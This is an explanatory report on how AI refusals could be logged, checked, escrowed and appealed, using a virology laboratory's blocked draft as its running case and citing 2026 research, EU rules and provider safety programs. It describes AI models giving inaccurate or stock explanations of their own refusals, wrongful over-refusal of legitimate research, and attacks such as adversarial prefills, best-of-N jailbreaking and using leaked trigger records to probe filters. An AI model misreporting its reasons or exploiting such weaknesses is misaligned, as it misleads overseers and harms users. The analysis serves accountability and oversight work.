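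Any reason a model states when it refuses is itself model output. Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. The operator can log this passage, and a reviewer would naturally look there for the cause of the refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) tests whether the passage affects the decision to refuse or accompanies a decision the model has already made.

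In one experiment, four small open models each received 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, a model wrote five passages of reasoning and then up to five answers after each passage, for up to 25 answers per prompt. Another program scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the prompt alone determined the outcome, the scores wouldn't depend on which passage came before the answer.

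Suppose a model always refuses a prompt after one passage of reasoning and always complies after another. Its scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.5 across all the answers but zero within each passage, so the choice of passage accounts for all the variation. In the experiment, fixing the passage substantially reduced the spread for all four models. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the remaining spread averaged only 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the reasoning was fixed, although this model refused most of the prompts anyway.

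The reasoning is therefore worth logging, but the part that decides the outcome may not look like a reason. For one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate that larger model's output), the outcome on some prompts depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. Given a request about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 runs when its reasoning began by noting that someone was asking how to commit the crime. When the reasoning began by trying to figure out how someone might commit it, the average compliance score was 0.98. A reviewer reading the refusal would find a sensible objection to identity theft, but no sign that a slightly different opening would have led to a full answer.

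Yamaguchi and colleagues chose those prompts because the reasoning had a large effect on the responses, so most refusals are probably less sensitive to it. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, the decision formed more gradually. None of the four models is close to the most capable current models. The experiment also doesn't establish whether a model's reasoning contains everything that influenced its decision, and the researchers cite other work in which such reasoning was misleading or even fabricated.

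A reviewer might instead ask the model afterward why it refused, but the evidence on self-reports is worse. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers knew the true cause of each response because they had created it. They forced ten open models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, to begin their answers to 1,085 harmful prompts with supplied words, then let the models continue in their own words. Next they asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

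When the forced opening changed whether a model refused, the models labelled 25.3% of their responses as intended, on average. Qwen3-14B performed best, labelling about 87% of its ordinary responses and 13% of its forced ones as intended. The models with 3 billion or 4 billion parameters barely distinguished between the two, or labelled the forced responses as intended more often than the ordinary ones.

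The answers also depended on the question. When asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, the three larger Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not anyone had. So a model might disown a response when asked one question, yet answer no when asked about tampering.

The explanations are even more relevant to a refusal log. The models disowned forced responses 6,767 times, and the researchers used another model to sort their explanations into eight categories. About half of the explanations from Llama models cited a policy violation, about half from Gemma models cited a failure of safety protocols, and about half from Qwen models said only that the response was unintended. The real cause was always that the researchers had written the opening. None of the eight categories describes that cause, and only 0.4% of the explanations fell outside them. Each model family seems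 to have had a default explanation, which it gave fluently and largely regardless of what had happened.

Training improved the models' performance on the first question but not the second. For most models, it also made the forced openings more effective at producing harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues studied harmful answers rather than refusals, and larger models may describe their own behavior more accurately. Still, an operator shouldn't fill in the "stated reasoning" field by asking the model to explain its refusal afterward. An operator that does so should label the entry as a later self-report and keep it separate from reasoning the model wrote before refusing.

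### Checking a reason by running the request again

Reviewers can test some of the logged reasons instead of taking them on trust. The classifier's score is the easiest to test. If the operator has kept the classifier and the complete request, the reviewer can have the system score the laboratory's draft again and should get 0.81, within rounding error. A different result would suggest that the operator had logged the wrong score, the wrong version or an incomplete request. The original record should include a hash of the classifier's files so that the operator can't substitute another classifier unnoticed.

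Identifying the trigger takes a few more runs. The reviewer deletes the paragraph on culture conditions and scores the rest of the draft. If the score drops to, say, 0.40, the paragraph mattered. If it stays above 0.70, the rest of the draft was enough to cause the block. If two paragraphs are each enough on their own, the reviewer has to remove both to see the effect.

The reviewer can test the logged rule by changing only the part of the request that the rule covers. Here the rule concerns human viruses, so the reviewer might replace the cold virus with one that infects only tomatoes and adjust the details to match. If the score barely changes, the classifier is probably responding to laboratory language in general and is less selective than the logged rule implies. The result is suggestive at best, because the changed request will also differ from the original in ways the reviewer didn't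 intend.

Refusals that a model writes are harder to reproduce, since a model can respond differently each time. If it refuses a request 60% of the time, a single rerun has a 40% chance of producing an answer, and that answer wouldn't show that the original record was false. Twenty reruns would give the reviewer a rough refusal rate. A rate near 50% would also show that the laboratory's request was about as likely to be answered as refused. The reviewer could also regenerate only the final answer from the logged reasoning, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did, to test whether that reasoning reliably leads to a refusal.

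Some written reasons name a condition that the reviewer can change. Suppose the model had written that it refused because the draft didn't mention safety approval. The reviewer adds a sentence about the approval and runs the request 20 more times. If the model refuses as often as before, the missing approval was at most part of the cause. A reason such as "this could hurt people" gives the reviewer no specific condition to change.

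Reruns can't check the effect of an account signal, or of a web page that has changed since the model read it, unless the operator logged them at the time. Asking the model again why it refused would only produce a second self-report, which might match the first because both draw on the same stock explanation. The tests that work are also the ones an attacker would most want to run, so their results belong in the restricted record and not in the laboratory's reply.

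### What the EU AI Act requires

No law described so far requires an operator to keep a full reason record. The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these include systems used in recruitment, credit assessment, education, life and health insurance, and law enforcement, as well as AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A general writing assistant that helps a laboratory edit its methods section wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

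The central rule is the European Commission's *Article 12*, which requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the system after its release and overseeing its operation. The article doesn't mention refusals, but if a recruitment system declined to assess an applicant's CV, its provider could hardly monitor the system properly without logging that. The article doesn't list the fields that the log entry would need.

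Article 12 specifies in detail what logs must contain only for certain biometric systems, which identify people by comparing them with a database. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. This is closer to a full reason record than anything the act requires for other systems, but it doesn't include the inputs for searches that found no match.

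Providers, which develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, must keep the automatically generated logs they control, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Deployers, the organizations that use the systems, must also keep the logs they control. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a six-month minimum for deployers, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Neither duty entitles an affected person to a copy of the log.

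These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July, and there are now two start dates:

| High-risk systems | Logging rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and credit | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

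The Legal 500 points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on a further delay. The wording of Article 12 hasn't changed, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterward. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A recruitment system released in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the required logs if its provider made no significant design changes.

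Even full compliance might leave a reviewer short of evidence. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together, because many serious failures there come from confusion about who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. This suggests that refusal logs should also record what people did next. If a recruiter sees that the system declined to assess an applicant and skips to the next CV, the applicant's real grievance is with the recruiter's decision, which a log of the classifier's scores wouldn't contain.

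Another part of the July law may matter sooner for chatbots. Since December 2, 2026, the act has prohibited placing AI systems on the market if they can foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, and lack reasonable safeguards. Under the law's introductory text, safeguards such as refusal training, prompt guardrails and content classifiers should demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider that has to show its safeguards do this has a practical reason to log refusals.

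The European Union also gave its AI Office, which supervises many general-purpose systems, the power to order companies to explain their systems and retain data needed to check compliance. The office could use this power to preserve refusal logs during an investigation. But investigators would mainly want to know whether the system had refused enough, so a log built for them might hold thousands of correct refusals of requests for abusive images and nothing to help a laboratory contest a wrong refusal.

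## Who should be able to open the full reasons, and when?

An operator that logs everything a reviewer needs still has to decide who stores the records, who holds the encryption keys and who may read them. These can be different parties. In one system now in public testing, a company owns the storage and the keys, but its own staff can't directly read the records.

AI providers and their business customers argued about custody for much of 2026. The providers wanted to catch attacks that span many requests, so they built systems to detect misuse, not to hear appeals. But for many large customers, these systems will affect whether anyone can compile a full record of the reasons for a refusal.

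### Provider custody

Many businesses used Claude under zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A detailed refusal reason would help this attacker choose the next variation, so an operator that gives users more detailed reasons has a stronger case for keeping their attempts long enough to compare them.

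By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a member of a small approved group can open it, and every access goes into a log that reviewers can't suppress or modify. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, except in rare cases where its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Anthropic could adapt this to appeals fairly easily. An appeal from the virology laboratory could trigger the same controlled access that a safety flag triggers now, and the log would record who had read the draft. At present, a reviewer who opened the draft would mainly check whether the laboratory was dangerous, and might never ask whether the refusal was a mistake.

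The access log also protects customers better against a prying reviewer than against a dishonest company. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and get logs of access to their data, but the published policy doesn't mention any outside party that checks the main log.

### Customer custody

Anthropic expected the retention rule to be unpopular and thought it might lose business as a result, according to a company risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The customer either stores its own prompts and answers or lets OpenAI store them, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for suspicious patterns across related conversations. When they find one,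 the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity.

OpenAI's staff can't see the content even after an alert, except for images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which US law requires the company to report. A customer that wants to appeal or explain legitimate work can choose to share the relevant content. OpenAI said little else about appeals, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company hadn't explained how the system would handle false positives.

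Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, or EFS. The company acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that a person reviewing a flag can still confirm real misuse and clear false positives. But many customers, especially in regulated industries, wanted their own employees to do the review. Banks and law firms restrict who may see privileged or confidential material, and their own staff already have clearance.

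EFS entered public beta on November 23. Customers still have to keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but they can now store them in their own cloud accounts, according to Metz's Bloomberg article *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds a possible problem, but Anthropic can't open the conversations behind the alert.

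The customer's alert is a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). It includes the type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* describes how the customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

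The customer controls the storage, the keys and the access policies, but its staff can't read everything stored there. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the stored safety records can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and answers, in a protected format that the customer's own team can't directly read. One likely purpose is to protect the raw reasoning, which Anthropic also tries to stop users from extracting through prompts. The security team presumably has to find the flagged conversations in the company's own logs. The customer could probably still destroy the sealed records by deleting the files or the keys, even though its staff can't directly read them.

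The beta has gaps that would matter for refusals. On Anthropic's own platform, it covers requests sent through the Messages API, the ordinary route for prompts, but not uploaded files stored separately, batch results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. Real-time filters still work as before, so one could block the laboratory's draft without a Safety Case appearing.

OpenAI planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and to publish a technical white paper, but no such paper appears to be public. In November the company began testing a companion feature, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the feature processes encrypted prompts inside isolated hardware so that OpenAI's engineers can't read them even while the model is running. An operator using this feature could refuse a request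 that none of its employees could ever read, so any appeal would depend on the customer to supply the text. Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for this work, lists appeals and software updates among the challenges of such designs in *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

### What an outside auditor could see

| Arrangement | Who stores the content | Who holds the keys | Who may read it | What an auditor could see |
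|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud platform | The same, unless the customer adds its own | A few approved reviewers | Whatever Anthropic agrees to show |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer | The customer's staff, through its own logs | Safety Cases, one customer at a time; alert data from Anthropic |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer or OpenAI | The customer | The customer's staff | Alert categories and severities from OpenAI; content if a customer shares it |

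Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a biology filter blocks hospitals more often than universities for the same kind of work. If the provider holds the records, the auditor needs only that company's permission to compare records from all its customers. If customers hold their own records, the auditor has to ask each hospital and university separately. Those that agree may not be typical, because an institution with a grievance has more reason to open its files than one whose requests usually go through.

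The auditor would learn little about wrongful refusals from the alerts alone. OpenAI could report, for example, that it received 400 "biology" alerts in a month, 30 of them severe (these numbers are invented), but nobody could tell from those counts whether the underlying work was dangerous. The auditor would also need records of refusals that never triggered an alert.

Both systems serve business customers. Axios points out that OpenAI's doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic's 30-day policy doesn't change its existing rules for consumer accounts. A graduate student using a personal subscription therefore gets neither the new privacy protections nor a security team that might take up a complaint.

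Government officials may see information that neither customers nor auditors can. When Anthropic announced on June 30 that Fable 5 would return, it promised to notify the relevant US agencies of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them independently, and to provide early access to some future models and their safeguards.

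Testing a filter directly avoids much of the privacy problem. An official could run a thousand published virology papers through it and count how many it blocks, without opening any customer's draft. But Anthropic made the promise to help the government find weaknesses, and it reported only that government researchers thought the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". A filter that refused every biology question would also be very strong. The promise would help the laboratory only if the government also measured false positives and published the results.

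### Splitting a key three ways

In all these arrangements, the provider or the customer can block an outside reviewer by refusing to cooperate. Third-party escrow can prevent this by giving other parties the means to open a record. The simplest version gives the key to one trusted body, but that body could then read every record or lose the key. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published an alternative that splits a key into shares, so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

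Suppose the operator encrypts the laboratory's full reason record and splits the key among itself, an auditor and an appeal body, so that any two of them can open the record. In a toy version with small numbers, the key is 42 and the operator picks a random number, 58. It adds 58 to the key once for the first share, twice for the second and three times for the third, then keeps only the remainder of each sum after dividing by 97.

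| Holder | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 42 + 58 = 100 | 3 |
| Auditor | 42 + 2 × 58 = 158 | 61 |
| Appeal body | 42 + 3 × 58 = 216 | 22 |

To recover the key, the operator and the auditor double the operator's share and subtract the auditor's. This gives 6 − 61 = −55, and adding 97 gives 42. The other pairs can do similar calculations. The auditor alone knows only 61, which fits every possible key from 0 to 96 equally well, because for each key exactly one random number would have produced that share. Real keys can be nearly 80 digits long, which is far too long to guess.

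Each pair has a legitimate reason to open records and a way to abuse that power:

| Pair | Legitimate use | What they could do by colluding |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and appeal body | Decide an ordinary appeal | Read users' requests without the auditor knowing |
| Operator and auditor | Review a sample of refusals | Agree to ignore embarrassing records |
| Auditor and appeal body | Open a record when the operator won't cooperate | Leak users' drafts or the words that trigger the filter |

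The last pair is the main reason to require only two of the three shares. If opening a record took all three, the operator could block any investigation by withholding its own. But the operator can't stop the other two holders from misusing what they find, so it would reasonably want a say in who they are and how they protect their shares.

Even if the operator holds only one share of the key, it may still be able to read the record, because it wrote the record and created the key, and could have kept a copy of either. To keep the operator out, a scheme would have to create and encrypt the record inside hardware that the operator can't inspect, much as OpenAI proposes for Private Inference.

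If one holder loses its share, the other two can still open the record and issue new shares. If two holders lose theirs, nobody can open it, because the remaining share contains no information about the key. Suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance of losing its share while the record is sealed. The chance that at least two do so is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The chance of losing access would be 1% if one holder kept the whole key, and about 3% if all three shares were needed.

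These figures would be too optimistic if all three holders stored their shares with the same cloud company, because one failure could destroy every share. Each holder also needs its own copy of the encrypted record. Otherwise the operator could delete the only copy, and the other holders' key would be useless.

Access can also depend on how many people complain. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) proposes a system for people who will accuse someone, such as an employer, only if others do too. Several independent parties hold the sealed accusations and open them only after enough matching ones have arrived. An escrow for refusals could open a batch of records once, say, 50 users had contested the same rule. This would suit an investigation of a bad rule, but an individual appeal shouldn't have to wait for 49 others.

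### Purpose limits, logs and theft

A holder should have to state a purpose before opening a record. In the laboratory's case, the appeal body would cite the appeal number, and the auditor would cite the sample in which the record appeared. The scheme's rules could forbid either of them from using the draft for anything else, such as a report on the laboratory's research. Without such a rule, a laboratory with unpublished results might put up with a wrongful refusal rather than risk an appeal.

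Giving each record its own key makes these limits easier to enforce. If one master key protected a million records, a single legitimate appeal would let two holders read all of them. With separate keys, they could read only the laboratory's record. The operator could also encrypt each layer of a record separately, so that a reviewer who needs only the rule doesn't receive the trigger words.

Every opening should appear in a log that neither party involved can alter, and the third holder should get immediate notice. Anthropic's access log is a useful model for such a log. But a log can't record an opening if two people copy their shares and combine them on a laptop. To make that harder, each holder could keep its shares in tamper-resistant hardware that releases them only after writing to the log.

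The store would also attract thieves. When governments wanted access to people's encryption keys, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) warned that a system built to give authorized parties access also creates a valuable target for everyone else. A refusal archive would hold drafts and questions that users considered private, and its scores and trigger words would show what the filter catches. One stolen record might help an attacker reword one request, but 100,000 would be enough to train a passable imitation of the classifier, which the attacker could practice on without rate limits or monitoring.

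An operator can reduce the potential damage by collecting less. It might escrow every refusal's rule and score but work out the trigger only for appealed refusals and the auditor's sample. It could also store the scores separately from the requests. A thief would then need both stores, plus two shares of each key, to get the full map.

### Commit now, reveal later

An appeal reviewer needs the record as soon as the user appeals, since a laboratory with a paper due on Friday gains little from an explanation next year. A delay makes more sense for the public, who mostly want to know whether the operator behaved consistently. The operator can bind itself to a later release with a commitment, in these steps:

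1. At the moment of refusal, the operator's software writes the record and generates a long random value.
2. It hashes the two together. The result is the commitment.
3. It gives the commitment to the laboratory and adds it to a public list, with the date on which the seal should end.
4. It encrypts the record and the random value and places them in escrow.
5. On the release date, the escrow holders open the file and publish both.
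6. Anyone can hash them again and compare the result with the commitment on the list.

If somebody had changed the laboratory's score in the meantime, the hashes wouldn't match. A record that never appears is also easy to notice, because its commitment stays on the list after the release date.

Publishing the whole record in step 5 would also publish the laboratory's unpublished paper, so the operator should make a separate commitment for each field, each with its own random value. It can then reveal the rule, the score and the threshold without revealing the paper.

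A matching hash doesn't prove that the score was right. Kroll and colleagues suggest adding zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. An operator would first commit to its classifier and its threshold. After refusing the laboratory, it would prove that this classifier had scored the draft above this threshold. The laboratory would learn that the operator had used its declared system, but it wouldn't see the score of 0.81.

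Such a proof would immediately rule out the suspicion that the operator had singled out the laboratory and bypassed its own system. But producing one for a large neural network takes far more computing power than running the network, so an operator might offer proofs only for contested refusals or a random sample.

In the scheme by Frankle and colleagues for secret court orders, a judge approves surveillance, an investigator requests data and a technology company supplies it. These parties don't fully trust each other. They publish commitments and proofs so that outsiders can check that their secret actions are consistent without learning whom the order targets. For refusals, the operator would publish the commitment to the record, and the appeal body would publish a commitment to its decision. Once the record and the decision became public, anyone could check whether the operator had carried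 out the decision.

The scheme also lets courts calculate joint statistics without revealing their individual figures. Three AI companies could use the same idea to publish the total number of refusals they had reversed on appeal. Each would split its own number at random into three parts that add up to it, keep one part and send one to each of the others. Each would then add the part it kept to the two it received and publish the sum. The three published sums add up to the total, but no company learns another's number. In practice they would use remainders, as in the key example, so that the parts reveal nothing about the numbers. This might persuade companies to report figures they would otherwise hide. A regulator trying to find the worst of the three would still need the separate numbers.

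The court scheme was a research proposal. MIT CSAIL (2018) quoted Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, who hoped that court administrators would embrace better public oversight "once this proof of concept becomes reality". Smith's earlier research shows why a release date matters. Judges in Houston had sealed thousands of surveillance orders "until further order of the court", and nearly all of them were still sealed years later. Probably nobody had decided to keep each one secret forever, but nobody had a particular reason to reopen it either. An operator's sealed refusals would likely stay sealed too unless the seal ended by default.

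### Choosing the release date

Software security has long handled a similar problem by disclosing in stages. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and the public later. As of 2025, Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw it reported. If a fix came out in time, the team generally waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that people could install it. If no fix came out, the team published after 90 days, though it sometimes allowed a short extension.

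Project Zero's 90-day deadline has force because the software maker doesn't control publication. With refusals, the operator usually holds the only record of its own mistakes, so if it promised to publish after 90 days and didn't, no one else could. Escrow would make refusals more like Project Zero's case, because the auditor and the appeal body could release the record without the operator.

Refusal reasons could be disclosed sooner than software flaws, because an operator can replace a hosted filter for everyone at once and users do not need the extra 30 days to install a fix. But it is harder to tell when a filter has been fixed. A software patch usually closes a particular hole, and outsiders can test whether it did. Retraining a classifier changes its scores on many kinds of requests, perhaps including some it handled correctly before.

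The operator could choose among these release rules:

| Release rule | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| After a fixed time, such as 90 days | Anyone can see when a release is late | The filter may still be in use |
| After a fix | The known flaw is gone, or at least smaller | The operator decides what counts as fixed, and many refusals involve no flaw |
| When the filter or model retires | The old scores no longer decide anything | The replacement may behave in much the same way |

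Fable 5's biology filter shows how much the choice can matter. Anthropic launched it in June and announced a retrained version in August. A rule that opens records when a filter is retired would have opened the first ones after about two months, while a 90-day rule would have kept them sealed until September. If Anthropic had kept the same filter for three years, the retirement rule would have been much slower.

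An old reason may still help attackers after its filter is replaced. The next version is probably trained on many of the same written rules and examples, and any biology filter is likely to flag laboratory vocabulary. A fix may also be narrow. After Amazon's researchers reported their bypass, Anthropic trained a classifier against that technique, but the old records may still reveal other weaknesses. A model's retirement is an even less reliable sign that the reasons are safe to open, because an operator can put the same filter in front of several models.

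The auditor could test whether old records are still sensitive. It would take, say, 200 refused requests and edit each one as its logged triggers suggest, such as by removing a flagged phrase, until the old filter let it through. It would then run the original and edited versions through the current filter. If the current filter blocks the original but passes the edited version in 150 cases, the old reasons are still a good guide to getting past it. If that happens in only 5 cases, they have probably lost most of their value to an attacker. The operator shouldn't run this test alone, since it has an interest in finding that the records are still dangerous to release.

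A sensible policy would give each layer its own release date. Counts of refusals could come out every quarter and the wording of a rule soon after the operator replaced it, while scores and triggers waited for the test. The seal should also have an outer limit, perhaps two years, after which the operator would have to persuade the auditor to extend it for another six months. The public list could show how many records were on their second or third extension.

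Jailbreak reports need a faster schedule, because an attacker may already be using the technique. In its draft severity scale, Anthropic considers the effort a jailbreak takes, how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for and how easily others can find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it confirms the severity. The same scale could help decide how long to seal a refusal record that points to a weakness. Hiding the record protects very little if the technique is already widely available online.

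### Thirty-day deletion and a 90-day seal

Privacy rules can require an operator to delete a record before its release date. Suppose the invented operator deletes content after 30 days but seals its reasons for 90. It refuses the laboratory on March 1, deletes the draft and the rest of the record on March 31, and has to open the seal on May 30. The commitment will still be on the public list, but the record needed to check it will be gone. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the operator deleted the record to follow its privacy policy or to hide an embarrassing refusal.

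An auditor who came to take a sample on the last day of a 90-day quarter would also have trouble, because the records from the first 60 days would be gone. Sampling every month, or having the software pick records at random on the day of refusal, would avoid this.

The operator could exempt refused requests from its deletion rule. These are a small share of traffic, so it would keep far less than if it stored everything for 90 days. But refused requests are likely to include many of the most sensitive ones, and a hospital that has promised its patients zero retention can't make an exception for questions that triggered a filter. Anthropic's existing exception for flagged data may not cover ordinary refusals, because the policy describes such cases as rare and doesn't say whether a refusal counts as a flag.

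A better solution is to divide the record. The laboratory keeps its draft, as it would anyway. The operator keeps the rule, the score, the threshold, the versions and a commitment to the draft, and records the trigger as "paragraph 14" without copying the text. The operator can then delete its copy of the draft after 30 days. If the laboratory appeals on day 60, it supplies the draft, and the reviewer checks it against the commitment.

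This would also work under customer custody, where the customer already holds the content but not the operator's reasons for a block. The public descriptions of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing mention alerts, categories and severities, but not the rule or threshold behind a particular block. Either company could record the rule or threshold in a sealed file in the customer's storage, locked with a key that the customer and an appeal body would have to use together.

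A divided record is less useful for people who don't keep copies, such as someone who types a quick question into a phone. The app could save refused messages on the user's device, but the operator would still need to keep any hidden instructions or web pages for longer, or accept that some old appeals will fail.

When the operator deletes a record, the deletion should leave a trace. Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* includes "accountable deletion" in its proposal for secret legal records. For each deleted refusal record, the operator could add a signed entry to the public list with the deletion date and the policy that required it. A record deleted on day 12, shortly after a journalist asked about it, would then stand out from the thousands routinely deleted on day 30.

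An appeal should pause deletion. If the laboratory objects within 30 days, the operator would keep the whole record until the reviewer decides, and could then delete it on the usual schedule. The refusal notice would have to state the deletion date, or many users would learn of the deadline only after missing it.

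## Can someone appeal a refusal without knowing the full reason?

A user can usually appeal a refusal without knowing the full reason, provided that the reviewer knows it and the user knows roughly what to respond to. A user given only a one-word label can still win, because a careful reviewer may spot the mistake unaided, but that user can't correct anything the reviewer has misunderstood.

### The laboratory's appeal

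Suppose the virology laboratory receives the label "bio", a record number and a link for appeals. The label doesn't show whether the classifier misread the draft or correctly followed a broad rule, so the laboratory can't tell whether to explain the draft or challenge the rule. At this point it needs a gist that gives the wording of the rule.

The laboratory then states its purpose and supplies context, which might include its biosafety committee's approval. That approval helps if the reviewer fears an accident, but not if the reviewer fears that a stranger could copy the method. To help laboratories send relevant evidence, the operator could publish the questions its reviewers ask under each rule, such as whether the method is already in print and whether the virus can seriously harm a healthy person. Everyone would see the same questions, so publishing them would reveal nothing about a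 particular request, although a dishonest applicant could use them to decide what to lie about.

Next, the reviewer opens the full record and reads the paragraph on culture conditions. She might notice an unusually low incubation temperature and mistake it for a trick to raise the yield, when many cold viruses grow best in cool conditions, like the inside of a nose. The laboratory could clear this up in one sentence, but it doesn't know the question has come up. To avoid pointing to the trigger, the reviewer can ask for an explanation or a published source for every method in the draft, which might take the laboratory an hour or two.

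The block may have come partly or entirely from something other than the draft, such as a writing assistant's hidden instructions or the account's history. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic restricted some suspicious accounts to older models. If the laboratory's account were under a similar restriction, a successful appeal over one paragraph wouldn't lift it. The reviewer should therefore tell the laboratory if the account's history or other material outside the draft played a part, but need not give details. Otherwise the laboratory can't dispute these causes.

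Finally, the reviewer decides. "Appeal rejected" would leave the laboratory unsure whether to send more evidence, cut the methods section or complain to an outside dispute body, if there is one. A few standard replies would be enough:

- The filter made a mistake.
- The rule covers this draft, but the operator is making an exception.
- The rule covers this draft, and the operator is not making an exception.
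- The reviewer couldn't verify a particular claim or document.

The last reply has to name the claim or document, which is safe because the laboratory supplied it. None of the four replies mentions a score, a paragraph or a trigger word.

If the laboratory wins its appeal, the operator still has to let its work through the filter. The operator could allow only the exact text it refused, but the laboratory's next edit or question might trigger another block. An exception covering the laboratory's work on this paper for a month would be more useful but somewhat riskier.

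### What a refused user can do now

Anthropic offers parts of this procedure. Its apps have a "Send feedback" button for blocks that seem unrelated to the listed categories and for legitimate security work that keeps falling back. Anthropic writes that these reports help it narrow and improve its safeguards, but it doesn't promise the sender a decision. It also tells developers to send support the request ID after a repeated "reasoning_extraction" refusal. Like the laboratory's record number, this ID could let staff look up the request, if the company still has the data. It is unclear what support staff can do about a mistaken block.

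Professionals have another option, which is to get permission in advance. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page that the company updated in October, describes three levels of access with fewer cybersecurity blocks:

| Level | Examples of work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
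| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None, since Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

To prove their identity, individuals need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must also supply their registration details and attest to certain security controls. Anthropic retains members' data by default to monitor for misuse, and it warns that approved users may still be blocked from doing work that their level allows.

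The cybersecurity program does not help the virology laboratory, because biology filters apply at every level. The laboratory would need the separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organizations access to Claude's most capable models for internal research and development. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* serves a similar purpose but accepts only select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

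A laboratory that writes a hundred drafts a year is better off applying once to a verification program than appealing every refusal. But the program assesses only the applicant. Nobody decides whether the filter was wrong to block the draft about the cold viruses, so it will block a similar draft from the next laboratory. A graduate student working alone on a personal account also can't use a program for organizations.

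Organizations that fail verification can face the same problem as refused users. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave five kinds of reason why an organization might not have access, including doubts about its identity, the legal environment it operates in and who its work is ultimately for. It said that one or more of these might apply. Applicants can try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but a security firm that doesn't know whether Anthropic doubted its identity or worried about its military customers can't tell what evidence to strengthen. (Anthropic's emails to individual applicants may be more specific.)

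### Account bans and appeals

Anthropic does run an appeal process for banned accounts, and it publishes the results. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives these figures for January to June 2026:

| | Number | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 11.4 million | 100% |
| Appeals | 398,000 | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans | 42,000 | 0.4% |

The figures cover bans, which shut a person out of the service. They can't be used to work out how often Claude wrongly refuses a request, because a refusal stops only one request and someone can receive many without being banned.

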